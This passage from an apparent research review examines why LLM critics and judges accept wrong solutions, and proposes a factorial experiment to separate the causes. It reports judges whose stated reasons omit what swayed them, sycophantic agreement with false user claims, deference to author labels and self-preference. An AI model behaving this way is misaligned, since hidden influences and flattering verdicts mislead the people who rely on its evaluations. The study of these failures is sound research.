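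A model that rewrites a solution in a more confident tone may also correct a step, drop a qualification or add support. Changing "x is probably 4" to "x is 4" changes the claim. Researchers therefore need to check that the answer and every step are unchanged. They also need, for comparison, a rewrite that keeps the original tone, because any rewriting can affect the critic's verdict.

Hiding a solution's reasoning from the critic removes useful evidence along with anything persuasive. A critic that sees only "x = 4" may have to solve the problem itself. A proof without its reasoning leaves the critic nothing to judge, so this test works best on problems with a short final answer.

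In one test in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, judges saw the same summary under different author labels, so differences in wording could not explain a change of verdict. But relabeling changes only what the critic is told about the author, so the text still has its real author's style and mistakes.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose between two responses with invented source labels. Swapping the labels "human expert" and "unknown source" changed how often GPT-4o chose the first response by 18 percentage points. Swapping "human" and "unknown source" changed it by 7 points. A claim of authority can therefore sway a judge, but the experiment can't show whether the judge would favour real expert writing without the label. Relying on the label is partly reasonable, since experts often give better answers.

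Swapping the generator has the opposite weakness, because it changes style, length, accuracy and the subtlety of the errors all at once. Roytburg and colleagues' control removed some of these differences by keeping the question the same, and in one analysis the error too. Researchers could remove more by having a third model reword all the answers.

### Where the wrong solutions come from

A strong generator corrects some of its errors before a critic sees its solutions. Suppose its first drafts include 100 solutions with an obvious error and 100 with a subtle one, and it then fixes 90 of the obvious errors but only 20 of the subtle ones. A critic that catches 90 percent of obvious errors and 20 percent of subtle ones would accept 45 percent of the wrong first drafts but 72 percent of the solutions that are still wrong after the fixes. Its false acceptance rate would rise even though the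 critic hasn't changed.

Errors that researchers plant can be too easy to detect. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes an early test set on which judges' total scores correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 with the true totals, which left no judging errors to study. The final version often replaced a missing fact with a sentence that made a different claim about the same sub-topic. Even then, an answer's sentence count correlated at 0.63 with its true total, so a judge could have scored answers fairly well by counting sentences.

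Whether a model seems to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones can depend on which wrong answers are used. Cacioli measured how much probability three small models gave to correct and wrong answers to trivia questions. When the wrong answers were the model's own, a version of $d'$ that allows for unequal curves was about zero in most conditions. With randomly chosen wrong answers, it was between 1.7 and 3.4. The models' own errors were fluent enough that this measure mostly failed to separate them from correct answers.

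Flawed answer keys can make a critic appear to accept wrong solutions when those solutions are correct. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, but the scoring program marks 21 of those as wrong. A perfect critic would then appear to accept 21 of 51 wrong solutions, or 41 percent, while rejecting none of the correct ones. A manual check of 1,200 judgments made by Cacioli's scoring program found a similar missed-match rate of 30.1 percent, mostly because the lists of acceptable answers were incomplete or the models' answers were wordy.

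If the critic judges the same solutions in every condition, errors in the answer key inflate its false acceptance rate in all of them but are less likely to create a difference between conditions. These errors can easily create a difference when the generator changes between conditions, because the grading program may mark more correct answers as wrong when they come from a wordier model.

### Giving the critic an answer, or asking for its own

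Giving the critic a reference answer should reduce false acceptances whether they come from ignorance or from trust in the author. Giving it a relevant fact or a calculator would be more informative, because it could then check the solution without being told the answer. If the critic uses this help correctly, gets a result that contradicts the solution and still accepts the solution, lack of information isn't the cause.

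If the critic solves the problem before it sees the candidate solution, the candidate can't influence the critic's answer, but the critic may still make the same mistake. If false acceptances then disappear, anchoring is a likely cause. If they persist and the critic's own answer contains the same error, the critic probably makes that mistake on its own, as the models in VeriMap usually did.

### Reversing the question and comparing training stages

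Asking "Is this solution wrong?" instead of "Is this solution correct?" can test whether the critic has learned to agree, but the prediction depends on what it agrees with. A critic that agrees with the solution should answer "no" and still accept it, while one that agrees with the questioner may answer "yes" and reject it.

The reversed question also suggests that something is wrong, which may make the critic search harder. Asking the critic to choose between "correct" and "wrong", with the order varied, removes that hint, but it also leaves the critic with no suggestion to agree with.

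Comparing training stages is the most direct test of learned agreement. Cacioli compared Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning. The two versions separated correct from wrong answers about equally well (1.45 before and 1.39 after), but $c$ fell from −1.92 to −2.40, which is the pattern learned agreement predicts. However, Cacioli measured the probability each model assigned to its own answers, not its verdicts on other solutions, and the comparison doesn't isolate preference training from the rest of instruction tuning.

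Researchers would avoid both problems by having checkpoints from just before and after preference training judge the same solutions. The earlier checkpoints may not follow instructions reliably, so researchers could compare the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" as the next word instead of relying on a written verdict.

### Why critics' own reasons are poor evidence

Models often leave out what influenced them, so asking a critic why it accepted a solution would be simpler but unreliable. Marioriyad and colleagues tested for such omissions with 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. The texts carried labels about the author's identity, age, gender, ethnicity or education, or the date of writing. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and gave a choice and a brief reason each time.

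The table gives some of the results. A positive shift means the judge favoured the response labelled as new or as written by an educated author. For ethnicity, a negative shift means the judge favoured the response labelled as written by a white author.

| Judge | Material | Label | Shift in choices (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual explanations | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 0% |
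| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual explanations | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual explanations | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3-27B | Factual explanations | Black or white author | 0 | 25% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices of stories depended heavily on the supposed date, but the reasons it gave never mentioned the date. In the ethnicity results, by contrast, judges often mentioned a label that had almost no net effect on their choices. Stated reasons are therefore unreliable evidence of what influenced a choice, whether they mention a factor or omit it.

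The set-up may have made the reasons worse. The required format made the judge state its choice before giving a reason, and the prompt asked why the chosen response was better, which invites a defence of that response's quality more than an explanation of what influenced the choice. The judges were also choosing between two responses rather than accepting or rejecting one.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* studied how reasons change to fit a verdict. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries, which in most tests were two paraphrases that the same model had written. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarizing program. In one condition, the judges saw misleading labels first and then the true ones. With the ordinary prompt, they reversed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts.

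That rate is hard to interpret because the judges were never asked for a second verdict with the labels unchanged. The ordinary judges also almost never declared a tie, even between equivalent summaries, so many of their first choices may have been arbitrary and easy to reverse.

The paper also tested whether judges reward irrelevant features and then describe them as merits, such as praising redundant text for its "detail". When one summary contained redundant text, 30 to 55 percent of the ordinary judges' explanations used language matching this cue. Telling judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency raised the share to 48 to 70 percent. Making them write down quoted evidence before scoring, and score only from those notes, lowered it to 15 to 26 percent.

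That evidence-first method also lowered the reversal rate to between 5 and 22 percent once the true labels appeared. Some of this stability comes from the method's design, because the judge cannot edit its notes. The paper reports no confidence intervals, and one of its measures of how much explanations changed looks wrong. The reported distances between explanations for the same verdict average 0.75 to 0.81. By the paper's formula, this implies that the explanations' embeddings pointed in largely opposite directions, which is unlikely for two texts about the same summaries.

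*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint it received. A model can also mention a hint and then reject it or rely on its own reasoning. Acknowledgments are also difficult to count. Human annotators recognized only 36 percent of the statements that gpt-oss-20b flagged as acknowledging a hint's influence on an answer, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o.

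Researchers can still use the parts of a critic's reasoning that they can check, such as a claim that line 12 divides by zero. It is much harder to verify a claim that the critic accepted the solution because the argument was sound.

### What internal probes could add

*Probes*, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could help show what a critic detects in a wrong solution that it accepts. If the critic shares the mistake, its activity for the wrong solution should resemble its activity for correct ones. If it has learned to agree, it may detect the error and still accept the solution. If it cannot check the work, a probe should find little difference in its activity between correct and wrong solutions.

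Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for such differences when models agreed with a user. Their main tests used arithmetic problems and simple facts that the models demonstrably knew. For example, a user might say that 18 − 12 is 5 and ask what the model thinks. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity for each type of response and used the differences between these averages as directions.

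In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with true and false claims were almost identical, but by layer 25 they were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.07. In the middle layers, the directions separated the two kinds of agreement almost perfectly, even though both responses repeat the user's answer. A model can therefore endorse a false claim while its internal activity still distinguishes that claim from a true one.

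Vennemeyer and colleagues then added the direction for false agreement to the model's activity, a technique called *steering*. On average across layers, this changed agreement with false claims by 16.6 percentage points and no other behaviour by more than 1 point. They conclude that the two kinds of agreement have separate mechanisms.

The steering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because before steering the model already agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. Strengthening a single general tendency to agree would also have increased only false agreement, since true agreement had no room to rise. A test on questions about common misconceptions partly avoids this problem, because the model already agreed with false claims in 49.8 percent of its responses. On those questions, steering affected false agreement 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behaviour.

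These findings may not transfer from one model to another. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to detect when a model gave in to a user on a fact or on an opinion. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). A probe trained on facts scored 0.91 on opinions in Gemma 3-12B, but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe for deference to users might therefore fail to detect a critic's deference to a solution, even if the critic does defer.

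Judges can also hold information that their verdicts do not reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. The verdicts matched human labels 45.6 percent of the time, while probes on the same judges reached 84.6 percent. Much of this accuracy could come from length, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9 percent. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position, formatting and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6 percent.

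This fits the idea that surface cues can outweigh better information inside a judge. But the probes were trained on human labels, so they could also have learned what this benchmark rewards. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, probes did no better than the verdicts once the researchers averaged over both answer orders (54.8 and 54.5 percent). Probes also didn't help on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time, which is closer to a critic's job.

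Mukherjee and Sitaram also point out that a probe shows only that information is present. Editing the internal activity can show that it affects the verdict, but doesn't prove that the judge used that information to reach its original verdict.

A probe may also detect the critic's upcoming verdict rather than whether the solution is correct. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe read a model's activity after the model had answered a question but before it was told to check the answer. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the model's later confidence in its verdict, and at 0.83 when the answer was wrong. To avoid this problem, researchers could train a probe only on solutions that the critic accepts and test whether it separates the correct ones from the wrong ones.

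Even a probe that predicts correctness may have learned only which problems are hard. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models write programs and then judge them with a single word. Predictors of correctness worked fairly well on a new benchmark, but largely because they identified problems on which the model tended to fail. They were much worse at ranking different programs for the same problem. Testing critics on correct and wrong solutions to the same problem would therefore better measure the information a critic has about a solution itself.

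Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model's verdict was right. They copied parts of the model's internal activity from one judgment into another to find the part that made the second verdict match the first. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe on that part outperformed the model's stated probability by 0.09 AUROC when the programming language changed. The advantage did not hold consistently for gpt-oss-20b, and no predictor of verdict correctness transferred reliably between benchmarks.

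*No Answer Needed* (2025) found a direction for correctness that worked across factual questions but failed on mathematical reasoning. So if such a probe detects no sign that a critic noticed an error in a proof, the critic may have missed the error, or the probe may be using the wrong direction.

### When $d'$ and $c$ mislead

The table of predictions assumes that researchers can separate a change in discrimination from a change in the bar. Cacioli's preregistered experiment shows how this assumption can fail. It varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, over 168,000 trials. Cacioli predicted that temperature would change the bar, measured by $c$, but not discrimination, as changing the rewards for each response does in experiments with people.

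As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, $c$ rose from about −2.9 to −1.4 at the extremes, and AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15. The models had not become more knowledgeable; on one set of questions, the untuned Llama model's accuracy fell from 59.2 to 33.6 percent. A higher temperature changed the model's answers as well as the spread of their probabilities, so the answers being judged changed along with the supposed threshold. A critic that judges fixed solutions avoids part of this problem, but temperature can still change any reasoning it writes before its verdict.

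Prompting did not shift the threshold cleanly either. Telling the models to be conservative changed $c$ by at most 0.11. It also made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8 to 11 percent of questions and slightly reduced their discrimination.

In Cacioli's experiment, the curve for correct answers was wider than the curve for wrong ones, which creates a further difficulty. Suppose the same is true of a critic, with wrong solutions centred at 0 with a spread of 1 and correct ones at 1.5 with a spread of 1.67. The table shows what happens if only the bar moves.

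| Position of the bar | Wrong accepted | Correct accepted | Calculated $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 69% | 88% | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 62% | 1.3 |

The calculated $d'$ nearly doubles, although the critic receives the same evidence. Under these conditions, a lenient critic will seem worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than an otherwise identical strict critic. A manipulation that only makes the critic more lenient could then be mistaken for one that makes solutions harder to check.

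Graded scores can avoid some of this trouble. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) studied how models decide whether to apply a user's stored preference, such as a liking for jokes, in a new situation. It scored each decision by comparing the model's probabilities for "apply" and "suppress" at the moment of decision. It measured discrimination with AUROC, which doesn't assume that the two score distributions have equal widths, and measured bias with the average change in the score.

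The study also compared three prompts. One asked only for the decision, another added a trivial second task as a control, and a third said that the model would next have to write a response to the user. For Ministral-3-8B on one benchmark, expecting to write a response moved the score toward "apply" by 3.0, while the trivial task moved it by only 0.1. AUROC fell by 0.05, which was within the range the researchers attributed to noise. It also fell slightly in most of the other comparisons, so a small loss of discrimination remains possible.

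Jang and colleagues then subtracted a constant from the score to cancel the bias. The share of unsuitable preferences that Ministral-3-8B correctly suppressed rose from 15 to 71 percent, but the correction generally made models miss some preferences they should have applied. Researchers could run the same test on critics by comparing the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect". If subtracting a constant removes most of the extra false acceptances that a manipulation causes and restores the original rate of false rejections, the manipulation mainly lowered the critic's threshold for accepting solutions.

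## How could one experiment measure several causes at once?

Several causes can act on the same critic, and one may change the effect of another. For example, a persuasive argument might matter only on problems the critic can't solve. To detect this, researchers need a *factorial* experiment, which varies several features and tests every combination of them. The experiment outlined here is a proposal, although researchers have already tried most of its parts separately.

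### The nearest existing experiments

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a candidate's real author from that of its stated author. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements, such as events and settings, from the same list of 200, then judged the sets on a 7-point scale. Every set used the same ready-made sentences, so the wording could not reveal which model had chosen it. Labeling a set as the judge's own selection instead of another model's raised its score by about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true.

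The real author made almost no difference in that test, but Chae and colleagues had paired sets that the judge scored about equally without labels, so there was little chance of seeing one. There is also no right answer to which story elements are best, so the scores can't show whether a label makes a judge accept more mistakes.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro each judge programs that both models had written. All the programs had passed a weak set of tests, but some were wrong and failed a more thorough one. Each prompt described the program as the judge's own or another model's, and the judge gave a probability that the program was correct.

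Telling DeepSeek that wrong programs were its own made it judge them more harshly, relative to correct programs, when the claim was true (by 0.043) and more leniently when it was false (by 0.063). These two effects differed statistically significantly, but MiMo showed no clear effect. Zhang points out that DeepSeek may have responded to whether the claim was true, or that a claim may sway the verdict more easily for one model's wrong programs than for the other's. Testing programs from more than two models would help to separate these explanations.

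| Experiment | Real author | Text | Stated author | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Fixed in the main test | Varied | Not given | Correct and wrong |
| Jin and colleagues | Varied | Fixed | Not given | Wrong, with a smaller balanced test |
| Chen and colleagues | Fixed | Varied | Fixed | Correct and wrong |
| Chae and colleagues | Varied | No written solution | Varied | No right answer |
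| Zhang | Varied | Fixed | Varied | Correct and wrong |

None of these experiments varies the real author, the text and the stated author together.

### The proposed design

The material would be mathematics problems with short, checked answers. Six models, two from each of three families, would act as both generators and critics. For each problem, every generator would supply one correct solution and one wrong one from repeated attempts, so the errors would be natural mistakes. The experiment would then vary three factors:

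- Source: the critic itself, the other model in its family, or a model from another family.
- Text: the final answer alone, the original reasoning, a hedged rewrite, or a padded rewrite.
- Stated author: nobody, the user, or another model.

These factors give 36 combinations, or 72 verdicts per problem for each critic, since every combination needs a correct and a wrong candidate. Giving the critic a reference answer in some conditions would add 12 more, for candidates shown as the answer alone or as the original reasoning, from each source, with no stated author. With 400 problems, the six critics would give about 202,000 verdicts, each in a fresh conversation. Jin and colleagues collected more than half that many in VeriMap, so the scale is realistic.

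Campos and colleagues' results suggest that the experiment should include both correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. In Zhang's experiment, 85 percent of DeepSeek's wrong programs and 78 percent of MiMo's had no matching correct program for the same task.

Zhang's results also show why every model should act as a generator. DeepSeek and MiMo were poor at telling correct programs from wrong ones, whichever of the two had written them, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.64. On programs by a much smaller model, they scored 0.89 and 0.79. If an experiment compared a critic's performance on its own programs only with its performance on a weak model's, the critic would seem blind to its own errors when those errors were just harder to find.

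Before judging anything, each critic would attempt every problem ten times. The researchers would record a *match rate*, the share of these attempts that gave the same answer as the candidate solution. A high match rate means that the critic tends to make the same mistake if the candidate is wrong, or that it can usually solve the problem if the candidate is correct.

Requiring both a correct and a wrong solution from every generator would exclude problems that a model always gets wrong, where its misconceptions may be strongest. Researchers could include some of these problems with only wrong solutions, because the analysis doesn't need equal numbers of correct and wrong ones.

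### One regression for leniency and discrimination

A *probit regression* can estimate each condition's effect on both $c$ and $d'$. Let $s$ be +½ for a correct candidate and −½ for a wrong one. The probability that the critic accepts is then

$$P(\text{accept}) = \Phi\Big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \sum_k x_k(\gamma_k + \delta_k s)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, the inverse of the $z$ used earlier. Each $x_k$ is 1 when condition $k$ applies and 0 when it doesn't. In the baseline, where every $x_k$ is 0, the critic sees only an answer from a model in another family, with no stated author.

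For baseline candidates, $z(H) = \beta_0 + \beta_1/2$ and $z(F) = \beta_0 - \beta_1/2$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $d' = \beta_1$, and the negative of their average gives $c = -\beta_0$. A condition's main effect, $\gamma_k$, is therefore how far it shifts judgments toward acceptance, and its interaction with correctness, $\delta_k$, is how much it changes $d'$. The tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) explains this form and refers readers to DeCarlo (1998) for a fuller treatment.

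The tutorial's example comes from a memory test in which people had to recognize words they had studied. Calculating by hand gives one person a $d'$ of 1.37. The regression gives 1.38, with a 95 percent interval from 1.07 to 1.68, so even 300 answers leave considerable uncertainty. If critics chose among four labels, as in JUPE, an extended regression could also allow for unequal curve widths.

Adding terms that multiply variables together can show how causes combine. Multiplying "original reasoning" by the match rate would test whether arguments matter more when the critic can't solve the problem. Zhang's result for DeepSeek corresponds to the product of three variables: real author, stated author and correctness.

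Generators also differ in how much they write, so the regression should include length. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges tended to favour longer text, but adding length to the regression barely changed the estimates of their bias toward their own output or that of models in the same family.

### Allowing for differences between problems and critics

A critic's 84 verdicts on one problem are not independent, because the critic may accept a very tempting wrong answer in every condition. The regression therefore needs *random effects*, which are adjustments for each problem. It assumes that these adjustments follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width.

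Each problem needs one adjustment for how readily critics accept candidates (bias) and another for how well they separate correct candidates from wrong ones (sensitivity). The two may be related, since *Generalized linear mixed modeling of signal detection theory* found a correlation between bias and sensitivity in its example data, especially across test items.

Random effects also make the coefficients describe a typical problem instead of pooled rates. If the adjustments for acceptance have a standard deviation of 1, a $d'$ of 1.7 on a typical problem corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.2 calculated from the pooled rates.

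The analysis also needs to adjust for differences between critics, including how strongly each responds to a condition. When Chae and colleagues assumed that all ten judges had the same preference for their own selections, they estimated it at 0.18 points, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.23. When they let the preference vary between judges, the average was no longer statistically significant.

An average can also hide effects that cancel out. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a pooled self-preference close to zero, partly because some judges favoured their own answers while others marked their own down. With only six critics, researchers should report each one's coefficients and be cautious about applying the average to other models.

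### Two critics with the same false acceptance rate

In this invented example, persuasive text causes one critic's extra false acceptances, and shared mistakes cause the other's. For simplicity, the example has only two sources and two kinds of text. The table shows the shares of wrong and correct candidates that each critic accepts.

| Candidate | Critic A: wrong | Critic A: correct | Critic B: wrong | Critic B: correct |
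|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other family, answer only | 44% | 85% | 44% | 85% |
| Other family, with reasoning | 74% | 97% | 44% | 85% |
| Critic's own, answer only | 44% | 85% | 74% | 89% |
| Critic's own, with reasoning | 74% | 97% | 74% | 89% |

Both critics accept 59 percent of wrong candidates on average. In the baseline, $z(F)$ is −0.15 and $z(H)$ is 1.05, so the intercept is 0.45 and $d'$ is 1.20.

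When Critic A sees the reasoning, $z(F)$ and $z(H)$ both rise by 0.80, so the main effect of reasoning is 0.80 and its interaction with correctness is zero. When Critic B judges its own work, $z(F)$ rises by 0.80 but $z(H)$ by only 0.20. The main effect is the average of the two increases, 0.50, and the interaction with correctness is their difference, 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60.

| Coefficient | Critic A | Critic B |
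|---|---|---|
| Intercept ($-c$ in the baseline) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Correctness ($d'$ in the baseline) | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Reasoning shown | 0.80 | 0 |
| Reasoning shown × correctness | 0 | 0 |
| Critic's own candidate | 0 | 0.50 |
| Critic's own candidate × correctness | 0 | −0.60 |

Seeing the reasoning behind a solution makes Critic A more lenient but doesn't affect its ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Critic B becomes more lenient when it judges its own solutions, and its $d'$, which measures that ability, also falls by half. Hiding the reasoning would help with Critic A, but a critic from another model family needs to judge Critic B's solutions.

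Self-preference could contribute to Critic B's coefficients, so researchers would next add the match rate to the regression. If the coefficients for the critic's own work then fall to about zero, shared mistakes probably account for them. This evidence would be weaker than the rest because researchers can only observe the match rate, not assign it. They could strengthen it by comparing the critic's wrong answers with identical wrong answers from other models, as Roytburg and colleagues did.

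Neither cause explains the intercept, because both critics already have a $c$ of −0.45 when they see a bare answer from another family's model. This is close to the −0.46 for bare answers in JUPE. The reference answers and the match rate could show how much of this remaining bias occurs on problems the critic can't check, and a training experiment could test whether preference training contributes to it.

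### How many candidates the experiment needs

Suppose a critic accepts 60 percent of wrong candidates in one condition and 70 percent in another. If the two conditions use different candidates, the number needed in each is

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 356.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level.

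Showing the same candidates in both conditions usually takes fewer candidates, because most verdicts stay the same. If 15 percent of verdicts switch to acceptance and 5 percent switch to rejection, researchers need about 155 candidates. If 20 percent switch to acceptance and 10 percent to rejection, they need about 234. Researchers can pair candidates this way when they change the text or stated author, but not when they change the source, because different generators make different mistakes.

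A change in $d'$ is harder to detect than a change of the same size in $c$. The formula for $c$ halves the $z$ values and the one for $d'$ doesn't, so $d'$ has twice the standard error, and detecting the change takes four times as many candidates. An increase in the acceptance rate from 60 to 70 percent is a shift of 0.27 on the $z$ scale. If the critic accepts around 65 percent of wrong candidates and 90 percent of correct ones, then without pairing, detecting a shift of 0.27 takes about 250 candidates of each kind per condition for $c$ and about 990 for $d'$.

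With 400 problems, an unpaired comparison for one critic could detect a change in $d'$ of about 0.42, so it could find Critic B's loss of 0.60 but might miss a smaller effect. Averaging over the other conditions would improve precision somewhat. Collecting more verdicts on the same problems cannot replace adding more problems. Chen and colleagues had only 19 tasks, so they grouped their verdicts by task in the main analysis.

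Some verdicts will change even when the request stays the same. When Zhang repeated identical requests at temperature 0, the judges' probabilities typically moved by 0.16 to 0.32. The experiment should therefore repeat some requests unchanged to measure this variation.

### Adding a training experiment

To test whether preference training teaches critics to agree, researchers need critics that differ only in their preference data. They could apply supervised fine-tuning to one base model, then train two versions on the same ordinary preference pairs. Both versions would also train on extra pairs, each containing one response that endorses a user's mistaken belief and one that corrects it. The researchers would always mark the endorsement as preferred for one version and choose the preferred response at random for the other, so that the second version would train on the same text without a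 consistent reward for agreeing.

The extra pairs should contain no reviews of solutions, because reviews could teach the model to approve solutions directly. They should also avoid the subjects of the test problems, or the training might teach the model misconceptions that it then fails to notice when it acts as a critic.

Researchers would first check that the version rewarded for agreement agrees more with users' mistakes on new questions. If it doesn't, the training has failed and they can't use its verdicts to test the explanation. Otherwise, both versions would judge the same candidates in the factorial experiment. A lower $c$ when no author is stated would show that agreement with users carries over to ordinary reviewing. A lower $c$ only when the user is the stated author would show deference to users, which can't explain why critics approve anonymous solutions.

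This comparison could follow the design of Zhang's training experiment, which studied faulty tests instead of agreement. The experiment compared two versions of a small coding model, trained on the same tasks with the same random seeds and computing budget. Only the tests that determined the reward differed. Each version had five training runs.

Each version needs several training runs because chance differences in training also change a model's verdicts, and collecting more verdicts from one run can't average out those differences. With five independent runs per version, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between versions that is about twice the standard deviation across runs. If the standard deviation of $c$ is 0.1, they could detect a difference of about 0.2.

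Researchers could train both versions from OLMo 2's released supervised fine-tuning checkpoint. Comparing OLMo 2's existing checkpoints from before and after preference training would take less compute, but it couldn't separate the effect of rewarding agreement from the effects of everything else in the preference data.

### Results that would refute each explanation

An experiment may be too small to detect a real effect as statistically significant. To refute an explanation, researchers can use an equivalence test, which tests whether an effect is smaller than a limit they set in advance. Cacioli suggests this test for signal-detection experiments. A limit of 0.1 in $c$ would be reasonable, since a shift of that size changes a false acceptance rate of 60 percent by only about 4 points.

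Such a strict limit requires much more data: about 2,000 correct and 2,000 wrong candidates per condition, given the acceptance rates used above and no pairing. The experiment might therefore find strong effects in a single critic but be unable to rule out weak ones.

In the table, "no more" and "unchanged" mean that any difference falls within the chosen limit. Each result would refute the corresponding explanation as a major cause of acceptance bias in the critic tested, but the explanation could still hold for another critic.

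| Explanation | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Surface cues | Adding the reasoning and hedging it both leave $c$ unchanged, even on problems the critic can't solve. |
| Length | Padding leaves $c$ unchanged or raises it. |
| Inability to check | The critic accepts just as many wrong candidates when it has a reference answer, or when it solved the problem in all ten attempts. |
| Acceptance by default | On problems it never solves, the critic rejects most candidates, including correct ones. |
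| Learned agreement | The version rewarded for agreement agrees more with users, but its $c$ as a critic is the same as the other version's. |
| Shared mistakes | On equally hard problems, the critic accepts the wrong answers it tends to give itself no more readily than other wrong answers. |
| Self-preference | The critic accepts its own wrong answers no more readily than identical wrong answers from other models. |

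The design doesn't test formatting. That would require another version of each solution, with the same wording laid out as a list.
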